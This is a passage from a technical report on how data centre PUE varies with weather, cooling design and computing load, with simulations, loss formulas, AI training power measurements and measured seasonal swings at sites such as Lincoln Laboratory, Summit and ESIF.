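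The framework that other researchers most often borrow is from Lei and Masanet (2020), *Statistical analysis for predicting location-specific data center PUE and its improvement potential*. It combines thermodynamic equations for the equipment with a statistical treatment of the inputs. Analysts rarely know a site's exact fan efficiency, chiller quality or approach temperatures, so the framework gives a range of PUE values for each location. Lei and Masanet also used Sobol's method, which divides the spread in a model's results among the inputs that cause it, and found that climate was the most important factor for sites with water-side free cooling.

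*The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads* (Lei, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to eight cooling systems in nineteen climate zones. The zones run from 0 ("extremely hot") to 8 ("subarctic/arctic"), and a letter marks the climate as humid (A), dry (B) or marine (C). Each combination of system and zone has a range of PUE values, depending on how well the site is run. The values form distinct clusters by cooling system, and within each cluster they are higher in hot or humid zones and at poorly run sites.

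The clusters overlap, though. A well-run site with a mediocre cooling system in a cool zone can have the same PUE as a badly run site with a better system in a hot one. A single annual PUE is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a site's overhead responds to weather.

Comparing such a model with real sites requires checking where each site measures its IT load. A simulation that takes the IT load at the servers gives a category 3 figure, so a company that measures it at the UPS output will appear to have a lower overhead, by 0.03 in the earlier 120 MWh example. That difference is about as large as some of the climate effects an analyst might be testing.

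*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to estimate hourly cooling for AI training sites across the continental United States. For each location, it uses the cooling system with the lowest annual PUE. That is sensible for energy cost, but it assumes every developer matches the design to the climate. A company that builds one standard design everywhere would see bigger differences between its sites. The system with the lowest annual PUE may also not be the best in the hottest hours, when a site's power supply is under most strain.

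### A simulated year in El Paso

El Paso, Texas, is a good place to see these effects because its air is dry and its temperature varies widely over the day and the year. Weller and Nichols (2026), in *Sustainable Data Centers*, simulated a theoretical datacentre there and another in humid Houston, using typical weather built from records for 2011 to 2025. They kept a 1 MW computing load running at full power all year, so any change in PUE comes from the weather. Power losses were a constant 7% of the IT load.

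The study modelled four cooling systems. Two of them allow the most direct comparison because both use a water-cooled chiller and differ only in their outdoor equipment, which is a dry cooler in one and an open cooling tower in the other. Both supply water at 24 °C to the computer halls. Whenever the outdoor equipment can make the water cold enough, the water bypasses the chiller.

Masanet reproduces the El Paso results by hour of the day and by month. He describes the dry-cooled version as having high PUE and low water use, and the tower version as having low PUE and high water use. He also notes that peak values can be far from average ones, depending on the cooling system, the time of day and the time of year.

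The pattern follows from the approach temperatures assumed in the table of chiller COPs. With 2 °C allowed for the heat exchanger, a dry cooler can supply 24 °C water without a chiller until the air reaches about 17 °C, and a tower can do so until the wet-bulb temperature reaches about 18 °C. A typical January day in El Paso runs from roughly 1 to 14 °C, so neither site needs its chiller. A typical April day runs from about 11 to 27 °C, so the dry-cooled site needs its chiller for around 14 hours. The tower site still doesn't need its chiller, because the air is so dry that the wet-bulb temperature stays near 13 °C even in the afternoon.

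In June the temperature rarely falls below 20 °C, so the dry-cooled site's chiller runs day and night and draws the most power in the afternoon, at about 36 °C. The wet-bulb temperature peaks near 18 °C, the highest at which the tower site can cool without its chiller. That site's chiller runs most later in the summer, when moist air raises the wet-bulb temperature although the afternoons are no hotter. A humid week in August can therefore add more overhead there than a hotter, drier week in June.

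A cooling tower helps much less in Houston. The air there is often close to saturation, so the wet-bulb temperature is only slightly below the dry-bulb temperature for much of the year.

The daily results hide part of the effect because Weller and Nichols average each hour of the day over the whole year, so the value for 3 p.m. mixes January afternoons with July ones. If a site's PUE at 3 p.m. is 1.08 for half the year and 1.26 for the other half, its average day shows 1.17 at that hour, which is not close to either. Typical weather files also understate the extremes, since they represent a normal year rather than one with a record heatwave.

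### Paying in water or in electricity

The tower uses less electricity, but it consumes water. On the 35 °C afternoon at 20% humidity, for every 100 kWh of computing, the chiller removes 105 kWh of heat and uses about 15 kWh of electricity, so the tower has to get rid of 120 kWh. If all of that heat leaves by evaporation, it takes about 176 litres of water. The tower also has to drain some water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind. Weller and Nichols assume that a third of the water supplied is drained, which brings the total to about 265 litres.

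The dry-cooled chiller would use about 27 kWh in the same conditions, nearly 13 more. So the tower uses roughly 21 litres of water for each kWh it saves. This is an upper estimate, since some of the heat leaves by warming the air rather than by evaporating water.

Power stations also use water, and *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) argues that dry cooling is better understood as moving water use from the datacentre to the power supply than as eliminating it. How much moves depends on the grid. Mokkapati and Das put the US average at about 1.9 litres per kWh generated. At that rate, the extra 13 kWh uses only about 24 litres at the power station, against 265 at the tower, so dry cooling saves a great deal of water overall. *Balancing Bits and Drops* reaches a similar conclusion for dry-cooled sites with a PUE of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 1.2 for an evaporative one.

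A different figure for the grid's water use can reverse the answer. SPX gives 7.88 gallons, or about 30 litres, per kWh for Arizona's power plants, which would put the dry-cooled site's extra water at nearly 380 litres and mean that the tower uses less water overall. Mokkapati and Das use about 1.6 litres for the region that contains Arizona. Much of this gap probably comes from hydropower, because analysts disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to the electricity. Masanet shows that this decision alone can change the US figure for hydropower from 4.32 to 84 litres per kWh. The lower figures seem better for choosing a cooling system, because a reservoir's water evaporates whether or not a datacentre buys a little more power.

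A litre drawn from a stressed desert aquifer is a bigger loss than a litre used by a power station in a wet river basin. *Balancing Bits and Drops* therefore weights water by local scarcity and warns against judging dry cooling on volume alone.

Spraying water on a dry cooler saves less electricity per litre than using a cooling tower. In the twelve western US cities that Mokkapati and Das modelled, spraying cut the electricity for heat rejection by a median of 30.5%, but it took 30 to 210 litres of water to save each kWh. Their system has no chiller, so spraying saves only fan power, whereas a tower saves compressor power. Mokkapati works for a cooling manufacturer. The cities they chose have dry air that suits spraying, so saving each kWh would probably take more water elsewhere.

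Evidence from working datacentres is more mixed than the simulation results. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) compares two of one company's sites and finds that annual PUE is 6.4 to 10.2% higher at a mostly non-evaporative site in Nevada than at an evaporative one. If the evaporative site had a PUE of 1.10, the difference would be 0.07 to 0.11, which is consistent with the physics. But Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) examines a sample of operating sites in several climate zones and concludes that design, use of free cooling and careful operation affect performance more than the type of cooling system does. Some dry and spray-assisted sites matched or beat the evaporative ones.

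These findings are compatible. The simulations hold the building and the weather fixed and change only the outdoor equipment, and the tower then uses less electricity, especially in dry heat. In a sample of real sites, the building, weather and equipment all vary at once, and operators are more likely to choose dry coolers where the climate suits them. For site planners, the Uptime result still means that a well-designed dry system in a mild place need not use more electricity than a tower.

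Operators can trade water use against energy use when they choose a cooling design, but that doesn't help them from one hour to the next. Lei and colleagues found that within each type of cooling system, PUE and on-site water use rise together, because hot or humid conditions make the chiller work harder and give the tower more heat to remove by evaporation. A site with a tower therefore draws most heavily on the local water supply during a heatwave, when other users do too, and a dry-cooled site puts its extra load on the grid at the same time. Hybrid coolers, which Weller and Nichols also modelled, can limit both because they can run dry for most of the year and use water only in the hottest hours. Masanet adds that operators can store water or chilled water on site, filling the tanks when demand is low and drawing on them at the peak.

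## How does the computing load change the overhead?

Even in steady weather, a site's PUE depends on how busy its computers are. Engineers calculate this effect by grouping the losses in each piece of equipment by how they change with load.

### Three kinds of loss

Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, uses three types of loss in its PUE calculator:

- Fixed losses begin as soon as someone plugs a device in, and stay the same whatever the computers are doing. Lights, control electronics, constant-speed pumps and the magnetic losses in a transformer's core all belong here.
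- Proportional losses rise in step with the load. At a steady COP, a chiller uses twice as much electricity to remove twice as much heat.
- Square losses come from electrical resistance. The heat in a wire or a transformer winding grows with the square of the current, so doubling the load quadruples the loss.

Call the IT power P. If the fixed losses add up to F, the proportional ones to a × P and the square ones to b × P², the overhead is F + aP + bP². Dividing by P and adding 1 gives the ratio:

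PUE = 1 + F/P + a + bP

Published models differ on which equipment has which losses. In *A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (2018), a power distribution unit has a fixed loss and a loss that rises with the square of the load, while a UPS has a fixed loss and a loss proportional to the load. Haggi and Morankar (2026), in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, give distribution units proportional and square losses but no fixed loss. They also model fan and pump power as rising with the cube of the cooling load, and the formula has no cubic term. This matters little at light load, where PUE changes most, because fans and pumps then use so little power that the fixed losses dominate.

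Take a site with F = 4 MW, a = 0.04 and b = 0.0002 per MW. These are round numbers for illustration.

| IT power | Fixed loss | Proportional loss | Square loss | Total site power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 4 MW | 4.0 MW | 2.0 MW | 110.0 MW | 1.10 |
| 75 MW | 4 MW | 3.0 MW | 1.1 MW | 83.1 MW | 1.11 |
| 50 MW | 4 MW | 2.0 MW | 0.5 MW | 56.5 MW | 1.13 |
| 25 MW | 4 MW | 1.0 MW | 0.1 MW | 30.1 MW | 1.21 |
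| 10 MW | 4 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.02 MW | 14.4 MW | 1.44 |

PUE hardly changes as the computing load falls from 100 to 50 MW. Below that it rises quickly, because the fixed 4 MW of overhead is spread over less computing. Newly opened company sites often have a high PUE for this reason. In principle, PUE also rises if the load is too high, because the losses that grow with the square of the load eventually outweigh the benefit of spreading the fixed overhead. Here that happens above P = √(F/b), or about 141 MW, which a site built for 100 MW would never reach.

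If the operator switches off half the servers, PUE rises from 1.10 to 1.13 even though the site's total power drops from 110 to 56.5 MW. Patterson and colleagues' example of the more efficient servers is the extreme case, because all the overhead was fixed.

Load also distorts comparisons between sites. Rasmussen's *Electrical Efficiency Measurement for Data Centers*, an older paper for Schneider Electric, compares a datacentre that has a PUE of 2.0 at 10% load with one that has a PUE of 1.7 at 70% load. The first has better power and cooling equipment and would have the lower PUE if both ran at the same load, but it is too big for the computers inside it. Rasmussen therefore wants every measurement to include the IT load at the time and the maximum IT load the site can carry.

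Weather affects the formula mostly through *a*. In the free-cooling example, the chiller with a COP of 6 added 0.175 to PUE. Adding that to *a* raises this site's PUE to about 1.28 at 100 MW and 1.38 at 25 MW. Higher load and cooler weather both lower PUE, so if a site fills up with computers between summer and winter, its PUE will fall for both reasons.

### A university datacentre that was filling up

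The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, a research datacentre in Holyoke that five universities share, opened in November 2012 with capacity for 15 MW. In *Analyzing the Efficiency of a Green University Data Center*, Pegus, Varghese and colleagues analysed readings from over 900 electricity meters there from May 2014 to April 2015. The average IT load was below 1 MW, less than 10% of capacity, and it grew steadily as the universities installed new clusters.

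The centre uses cooling towers without chillers for more than 70% of the year. Its chillers ran from May to September. Monthly PUE ranged from 1.285 to 1.509, with a mean of 1.377 over the year. The mean was 1.413 when the chillers were in use and 1.301 when they were not, a difference of 0.112.

The rising load and the end of the chiller season could both explain why PUE fell over the twelve months. Pegus and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the season. The chillers they metered drew power only in the warm months, when they were the largest part of the cooling load. They also argue that the IT load was too low for its growth to affect PUE much.

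That last argument is weak, because F/P changes fastest when P is small. If 0.25 MW of the centre's roughly 0.3 MW of overhead was fixed, growth in IT load from 0.7 to 0.9 MW would have cut the PUE by 0.08, which is most of the gap between the two seasons.

The monthly figures support the conclusion better than the argument does. The load kept growing from October to April, while the chillers were off, so if growth had a strong effect, PUE should have kept dropping. But PUE averaged 1.301 over those months, and no month in the whole year was below 1.285, which leaves little room for a long decline. PUE varied more in the chiller season, with at least one month well above the 1.413 average. Load may account for some of that, and so may the controls, which the managers were still adjusting. In May and June the centre pre-cooled its water with the towers before cooling it further with chillers,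 and the tower pumps used more power than they did in July. A second year of data would settle the matter by allowing a comparison of the same month at two different loads.

The low load also made metering errors matter more. About a quarter of the overhead fell under "other factors", which included a measurement error of a few tens of kilowatts. An error of that size would be negligible at a 15 MW site.

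Pegus and colleagues also estimated a separate PUE for each group of racks. Two groups each drew about 70 kW, but one had a PUE of 1.28 and the other 1.21, so the first needed about 5 kW more overhead for the same computing load. They attribute the difference to where the servers were placed. Ten servers in one rack need one of the cooling units that stand between the racks, while the same ten spread over ten racks need several.

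These two values are estimates. The centre did not meter each cooling unit, so Pegus and colleagues inferred its power from its fan speed, using a constant plus a term in the cube of the speed. They then divided the site's total cooling power among the groups in proportion to the power of these units. Because of the cubic term, spreading servers out does not always waste power. Two fans at 30% speed move as much air as one at 60% and, on the fitted curve, use about half the power. Spreading uses more power only when the units cannot slow down enough.

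In April 2015 the load was nearly the same day and night, apart from a dip of about 2.5% between 4 and 7 a.m., and the hourly PUE was almost flat when averaged over the month. This is consistent with the formula, since a dip that small would raise a PUE of 1.28 by less than 0.01 even if all the overhead were fixed. But the chillers were off in April, so these data don't show how PUE changes on a July afternoon.

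### The power a training run draws

The centre's users submit batch jobs, which wait in a queue and run whenever there is room. AI training also doesn't follow people's waking hours, because a run keeps thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) busy day and night. The GPUs are usually grouped into nodes, servers that often contain eight GPUs each. A node's rated power is the maximum the manufacturer specifies. In their study of AI training sites, Newkirk and colleagues put a node's average draw over a whole run at 70 to 80% of its rated power, and describe demand as flat by the hour and by the day.

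Measurements on real nodes give similar figures. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data. All the nodes had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and were rated at 10.2 kW.

| Workload | Nodes | Average power | Highest power | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a language model | 64 | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 75% |
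| Training Llama 13B, a smaller language model | 1 | 7.79 kW | 8.42 kW | 76% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 58% |
| Training an image classifier | 1 | 5.76 kW | 6.48 kW | 56% |

Fine-tuning adapts an already trained model. That run lasted only about two minutes, so its start-up period probably pulled the average down. No node came close to its rating. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) recorded a peak of 8.4 kW with the GPUs almost fully busy, 18% below the rating. A site that sizes its cooling and power equipment for the rated figure will therefore never quite use all of that capacity, even with every GPU in use. In the example site, this is the difference between the 100 MW and 75 MW rows, and it raises PUE by less than 0.01.

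Power fluctuates widely within a second during training. In most large runs, each GPU works on its own share of the data, then all of them stop to exchange results before the next step, and power drops at every exchange. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes measurements of an eight-GPU node that spent most of its time near 82.5% of rated power and about 12% of it near 25%. The weighted average of those two levels is about 76%, and hourly figures look steady because they average out the drops. That node was running a fine-tuning job by itself, and runs across many nodes pause more often.

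Nodes pause together, so adding more does not smooth out the swings in power. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power of jobs at NLR ten times a second on up to 16 nodes with four GPUs each. The standard deviation of total power grew in direct proportion to the number of nodes. If the nodes had varied independently, it would have grown with the square root of their number, or only fourfold from 1 node to 16. During one image-model job on 16 nodes, power ranged between about 12 and 48 kW. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the load of large clusters drops by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds.

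Swings like these are a serious problem for generators and the grid, but they barely change the PUE. They increase only the square losses, because the average of a squared quantity is larger than the square of its average. For the node that alternates between 82.5% and 25%, the square losses are about 6% higher than at a constant 76%. In the example site those losses add at most 0.02 to the PUE, so the swings add roughly 0.001.

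### How quickly the cooling plant follows

Cooling equipment reacts far more slowly than chips do. *Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer* (Grant, Bortot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main cooling loops of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, take minutes to respond, while thermal stress on the components builds up in seconds. This delay gives operators a reason to keep water flowing faster than the average heat requires, which adds to the fixed overhead.

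Haggi and Morankar represent the delay with a time constant. Each second, the heat reaching the cooling plant moves only a small fraction of the way towards the heat the computers are producing. With a time constant of five minutes, a one-second pause that cuts the computers' heat by 70% lowers the heat at the plant by about 0.2%, so the plant in effect receives the average heat.

Longer interruptions do show up in the PUE. A run sometimes stops to save its progress or to restart after a fault, and Vercellino and colleagues found that their fine-tuning jobs took about three minutes to get going. Suppose the load at the example site falls from 100 to 25 MW for ten minutes while the fans, pumps and other equipment keep drawing 10 MW. The PUE during those ten minutes is 1.40, much higher than the 1.21 the site would settle at if it stayed at 25 MW, but the PUE for the full hour is only 1.11.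 Many cooling devices also switch on and off in cycles of tens of minutes, so Rasmussen regards an hour as about the shortest period over which a PUE is meaningful.

### A thermal model of Marconi100

In *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation*, Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a model that includes the delay and the switching. It calculates the cooling system's electric power from the heat the computers produce and the outdoor temperature. They tested it on records from Marconi100, a supercomputer at the Italian computing centre CINECA that used both air and liquid cooling.

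It tracks the temperatures of the racks, the room air, the liquid coolant and the solid mass of the building, plus one for the equipment that rejects heat outdoors. Each temperature rises or falls according to the net heat flowing in. For the racks:

C × (rate of change of rack temperature) = heat from computers − (rack − air) / R₁ − (rack − liquid) / R₂

C is the amount of heat it takes to warm the racks by one degree. R₁ and R₂ are thermal resistances, which set how slowly heat passes to the air and to the liquid. A large C makes the temperature drift slowly after a change in load.

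The cooling equipment responds to temperature through a deadband, a range around the target in which the controller allows some drift. Suppose the target is 30 °C and the band is 4 degrees wide. With simple on/off control, the equipment starts at 32 °C, stops at 28 °C, and in between stays in its current state. The same computing load can therefore coincide with full cooling power or none. A staged controller divides the band into steps, so with four stages the equipment would run at half power at 29.5 °C. Ngwerume and colleagues multiply this fraction of full power by the equipment's rated electric power to get the cooling load.

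The study simulated the system second by second and averaged the results over 15 minutes to match the measurements. It then compared these averages with a baseline that calculates cooling power as IT heat divided by a constant coefficient of performance (COP).

| | Average error in cooling power | Root-mean-square error | Correlation between cooling power and IT heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | – | – | 0.22 |
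| Constant COP | 95.8 kW | 109.8 kW | 1.00 |
| Model, on/off control | 24.2 kW | 30.3 kW | 0.28 |
| Model, staged control | 23.5 kW | 29.9 kW | 0.28 |

The staged model cut the average error by three quarters. Over 520 days, it also followed the daily peaks and the variation within each day much better than the baseline. The two kinds of control perform almost equally well, so most of the gain comes from modelling temperature and control at all.

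The model is less reliable for conditions inside the building. Ngwerume and colleagues started from physical estimates, some adapted from a model of home heating and cooling, and calibrated them on a winter and a summer period. They then used an optimiser to adjust eight of the parameters to match total cooling power. The average error in total power rose slightly to 25.2 kW, and the error in rack temperature jumped from 2.0 to 15.5 °C. Fitting the air and liquid cooling separately reduced the power error to 22.6 kW, but the temperature error was still 4.2 °C. Quite different sets of parameters can produce similar electricity use, so a good match on power doesn't prove that the temperatures are right.

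The model also assumes that each piece of equipment uses a fixed amount of electricity per unit of cooling capacity. In the model, hot weather can make the equipment run for longer, but a compressor is as efficient at 35 °C as at 15 °C. For a site that depends on chillers in summer, this assumption would leave out much of the seasonal rise in overhead.

### What a fixed PUE misses

Like a fixed PUE applied to cooling, the constant-COP baseline assumes that cooling power is proportional to the computing load, which implies a correlation of 1. At Marconi100 the correlation was 0.22, so in a straight-line fit the computing load explains only about 5% of the variation in cooling power. The rest came from the weather, the controls and the building's slow response.

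The assumption that overhead rises in direct proportion to IT energy is still common. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues state it with the condition that other things are equal, and many estimates of training energy multiply the chips' rated power by the hours and then by a single PUE. The rated power usually causes a larger error in these estimates than the PUE does. If nodes with a combined rating of 100 MW draw 75 MW, the site uses about 83 MW, but multiplying the rating by a PUE of 1.10 gives 110 MW. That is 32% too high, although the error in the PUE itself is under 1%.

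A fixed PUE is less accurate for a particular season or hour. Haggi and Morankar simulated a campus in West Texas with an average demand of about 800 MW and found that outdoor temperature affected PUE more than workload size did. They conclude that a fixed percentage of IT load cannot represent the overhead. The result follows largely from the equations they chose, but it agrees with the measurements from Massachusetts.

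Multiplying a job's power by PUE can also lead a developer to choose the wrong site. Suppose two copies of the example site have the same weather, but one is running 25 MW of computing and the other 90 MW. The quiet site has a PUE of 1.21 and the busy one 1.10, so the developer expects a new 10 MW job to use about 12.1 MW at the quiet site and 11.0 MW at the busy one. But both sites already use the fixed 4 MW of overhead without the job. The job actually adds 10.5 MW at the quiet site and 10.8 MW at the busy one, so it uses less power at the site with the worse PUE.

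## How large are the daily and seasonal swings that have been measured?

Operators usually publish PUE as a quarterly or yearly average, which hides the daily swing and partly obscures the seasonal one. Most measurements over shorter periods come from research centres. Of the sites below, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre in Massachusetts, has the widest seasonal range.

### Lincoln Laboratory in 2020

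*Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a full year of PUE measurements from the laboratory's datacentre. The paper is mostly about capping GPU power to save energy when training language models, and it includes the measurements to show that a job's timing matters too.

The site's PUE averaged 1.05 in January 2020 and 1.49 in July. For the same computing, it used 42% more electricity in July, and its overhead was almost ten times as large. Even the July figure was better than the 2020 global average of 1.59 reported by McDonald and colleagues.

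They also measured how much PUE changed within each day. For each day they took the hour with the highest average PUE and the hour with the lowest, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the lower value. Over the whole year this daily swing averaged 7.3%. The monthly averages were:

| Month | Daily swing | Month | Daily swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.3% | July | 7.8% |
| February | 0.7% | August | 17.4% |
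| March | 0.8% | September | 12.4% |
| April | 2.2% | October | 8.1% |
| May | 11.5% | November | 2.9% |
| June | 21.7% | December | 1.1% |

The swing was below 3% in every month from November to April and averaged about 13% from May to October, so the annual average doesn't describe either half of the year well. These percentages are for the whole PUE, so the overhead alone swings by a much larger percentage. If the lowest PUE in a day is 1.20, a 7.3% swing means a highest PUE of about 1.29 and an increase in overhead of more than 40%.

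The swing in June was nearly three times the swing in July, although July is normally the hotter month. The likely reason is that the site crossed its free-cooling threshold and back on many June days, while in July the chillers ran around the clock. This is an inference, because McDonald and colleagues don't report when the chillers ran or whether the site had any.

Their hourly figures for 27 July fit the explanation. The lowest hourly PUE that day was 1.48, between midnight and 1 a.m., so overhead was 48% of IT energy even in that hour, compared with an average of 5% in January. Refrigeration running all night seems the only plausible cause. July's higher baseline also makes a given rise look smaller in percentage terms, but that effect is minor because the swing is smaller in absolute terms too. A 7.8% swing on a PUE of 1.45 is about 0.11, while a 21.7% swing on a PUE of 1.10 is about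 0.24.

The August swing is harder to explain because it was more than twice as large as July's, although August is usually almost as warm in Massachusetts. The nights may have been cooler that August, the operator may have changed the cooling settings, or the computing load may have varied more. An hourly record of chiller power would show which explanation is correct.

McDonald and colleagues give two figures for the swing on 27 July, 10.4% and 12%. The first is the difference between the 2 p.m. peak of 1.63 and the 1.48 just after midnight at the start of the day. The second is the difference between the same peak and a value of 1.46 ten hours later, at midnight. That value probably belongs to the first hour of 28 July, which would explain why it is lower than the minimum for the 27th. By the definition used for the monthly table, 10.4% is the right figure.

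Either way, the measure compares only the two most extreme hours of a day, so the gap between a typical afternoon hour and a typical night-time hour is smaller. A brief drop in computing load during one hour can also widen the measured swing, even if the weather is steady.

The paper doesn't describe the cooling system, the IT load or the position of the meters. Its training experiments ran on Nvidia V100 GPUs limited to 250 watts each, which fans can cool, so the hall was probably air-cooled. The seasonal rise is also consistent with air-cooled chillers. If refrigeration caused all of the 0.44 increase between January and July, and had to remove 1.05 kWh of heat per kWh of computing, its COP was about 2.4. That is close to the 2.6 to 2.8 that SPX Cooling quotes for air-cooled chillers, and far below what a chiller with a cooling tower can reach.

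### Summit, with towers for most of the year

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2018. It had more than 27,000 GPUs, and its operators designed its cooling to use warmer water than the laboratory's earlier machines did. *Resource Management*, a set of slides by Rogers, the laboratory's director of computing and facilities, gives the supply temperature as 21 °C. The water flows through heat exchangers in the rear doors of the cabinets and through cold plates on the processors.

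Cooling towers alone can cool Summit's water sufficiently for about 80% of the hours in a year. In the other 20%, mostly during Tennessee's humid summer, the water also passes through a second set of heat exchangers that contain chilled water at about 5.5 °C. The chillers can provide anything from a small part of the cooling to all of it, so Summit's energy overhead rises gradually.

Shin, Oles and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer*, combined a year of cooling-plant readings with second-by-second power readings from every node. Summit's PUE averaged 1.11 over 2020 and 1.22 in summer. They don't give an average for the remaining months, but if summer means three months and the computing load was steady, it was about 1.07. The summer overhead would then be about three times the overhead in the rest of the year.

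Those nine months include a period in early February when the PUE was about 1.3, higher than the summer average, because the operators took the cooling towers out of service for maintenance and ran the plant entirely on chilled water. That is about 0.23 above the more usual 1.07, which is roughly the overhead the chillers add when they do all the cooling. A developer who rented the machine for those weeks and assumed a normal winter PUE would have underestimated the overhead by a factor of about four.

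*Assessing the Facilities and Systems Supporting HPC at ORNL* (Rogers, 2019) provides a more controlled comparison, with figures for two runs of the same benchmark, High-Performance Linpack. The benchmark solves a very large set of linear equations and keeps the whole machine busy for about six hours.

| Run | Conditions | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2018, 3:30 to 9:30 a.m. | Autumn night and morning | 1.025 |
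| 24 May 2019, about midnight to 5:40 a.m. | Wet-bulb temperature at or above the supply target | 1.081 |

The overhead more than tripled between the two runs, from 2.5% to 8.1%, although chilled water supplied only a small part of the cooling in May. Both runs used the same machine and benchmark, so differences in computing load can explain little of the change. Both took place mostly at night, so the May result shows that a humid night can be enough to require the chillers.

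These values are lower than a full PUE would be because they leave out electrical losses. For the October run, Rogers divides 1,449 kWh of mechanical energy by 58,730 kWh of IT energy, so the result is strictly a partial PUE for cooling. Including electrical losses would probably change it only slightly, because Summit's transformers are about 99.5% efficient, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which ran the machine.

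Summit's PUE also varied with its computing load. The machine drew 5 to 6 MW on average, ranging from 2.5 MW when idle to 13 MW at peak, in a facility built for 20 MW. Shin and colleagues studied more than 150 sudden jumps in power between late July and the end of September 2020 and found that PUE fell as power rose, nearly mirroring it. The cooling plant took about a minute to respond to a jump, and it ramped down more slowly after a drop than it had ramped up.

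Because of this lag, the operators keep the plant ready for peak load at all times. Shin and colleagues say the resulting overcooling wastes the most energy in summer, when chillers provide the cooling. PUE was lowest and steadiest during long jobs that filled the machine, and higher and more variable during a stream of small jobs. A training run that occupies a whole cluster for weeks is closer to the long jobs.

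A site's seasonal swing also depends on how its operators run it. Between 2018 and 2019, the Summit team raised the supply temperature by one degree Fahrenheit (about 0.6 °C) and cut the water flow by roughly a quarter. Rogers reports that chilled-water use fell by 39% while the computers' energy use rose by 19%, so chilled-water use per unit of computing energy fell by about half. Different weather in the two years may explain some of that drop. Rogers attributes a saving of $40,000 to the one-degree change alone.

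OLCF reported a PUE of 1.14 during Summit's acceptance testing in 2018, and its engineers expected a sustained average below 1.10 in full production. Shin and colleagues measured an average of 1.11 for 2020, slightly higher than expected, and the February maintenance may account for the difference. If the maintenance lasted two weeks, it added about 0.01 to the year's average.

### Two computer rooms on one campus

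*PUE Baselining Methods and Resources* (Greenberg and Hammond, 2015) gives figures for two datacentres with very different cooling on NLR's campus in Golden, Colorado, where the air is dry. The smaller one, in an office building called the Research Support Facility, ran the laboratory's everyday business computing and drew about 200 kW. It was air-cooled, and used outside air and evaporative cooling to limit refrigeration. Its PUE was 1.1 to 1.2 in winter, spring and autumn, and 1.2 to 1.4 in summer.

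The larger one is the supercomputing centre in the Energy Systems Integration Facility (ESIF), which has no chillers. Becker, Sickinger and colleagues say in *Data Center High-Temperature Liquid Cooling and Heat Reuse Techno-Economic Study* that liquid carries away 95% of the heat from ESIF's computers, and that the water arrives at 75 °F (24 °C). Greenberg and Hammond put its annual PUE at 1.06 at the time. ESIF therefore had less overhead over a full year than the air-cooled room had in its best seasons. Weather can't account for the difference, because both are on the same campus.

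NLR reports ESIF's PUE as an annual average, which is low enough to limit how large the seasonal swing can be. Van Geet's *Targeting Water Saving Measures for the Highest Impact* gives a PUE of 1.034 for September 2016 to August 2017, with an average IT load of 888 kW. The overhead therefore averaged only about 30 kW, almost a tenth of which went to the small filter pump. If all of the year's overhead had fallen in the three summer months, the summer PUE would have been 1.136, assuming a steady computing load.

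The real swing must be much smaller than that, because pumps and indoor fans run all year. If the overhead in the other nine months was 2.5% of IT energy, the summer figure would be about 1.06. Heaters on the outdoor pipes may also add a little overhead in winter.

Weather may not cause the largest change in ESIF's annual PUE. Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Energy-Efficient Computing Research to Accelerate Energy Technology*, compare ten years of ESIF's annual values with the industry average and find 90 to 95% less overhead. They attribute a rise in 2024 to the centre running two supercomputers at once, Eagle and its replacement Kestrel, in a setup that staff had not fully optimised. More computing would normally lower PUE by spreading the fixed overhead over a larger load, so the temporary setup must have raised overhead enough to outweigh this effect.

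Clark and Strelka's ESIF time series, last updated in January 2026, can replace these limits with measured ranges. An analyst could also use it to compare summer and winter hours with the same computing load, which isn't possible with the Lincoln Laboratory figures.

### A site where the load barely moved

The datacentre at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in southern England processes about a tenth of the data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the datacentre's PUE ranged from 1.28 to 1.45 between 2020 and 2022. Its computers were more than 92% busy throughout and steadily drew about 1.2 MW, except when new equipment arrived.

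Because the load was steady, the seasons are a better explanation for the changes in PUE here than at Lincoln Laboratory or Summit, and Ding and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The overhead ranged from about 340 kW to 540 kW. The 200 kW difference would run about 25 of the eight-GPU H100 nodes that Newkirk and colleagues measured at a little under 8 kW each.

Ding and colleagues call the seasonal variation small, and it is small compared with Lincoln Laboratory's. But even at its lowest, overhead at the English site was higher than Summit's in an average summer, despite England's much milder climate.

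### The sites side by side

The table combines these records with data from the Massachusetts university datacentre that Pegus and colleagues studied. Values marked "est." are the estimates calculated above from published averages.

| Site and period | Climate | Cooling | IT load | PUE, cooler months | PUE, summer | Daily swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory, 2020 | Cold winters, warm humid summers | Probably air | Not reported | 1.05 (January) | 1.49 (July) | 7.3% on average, 21.7% in June |
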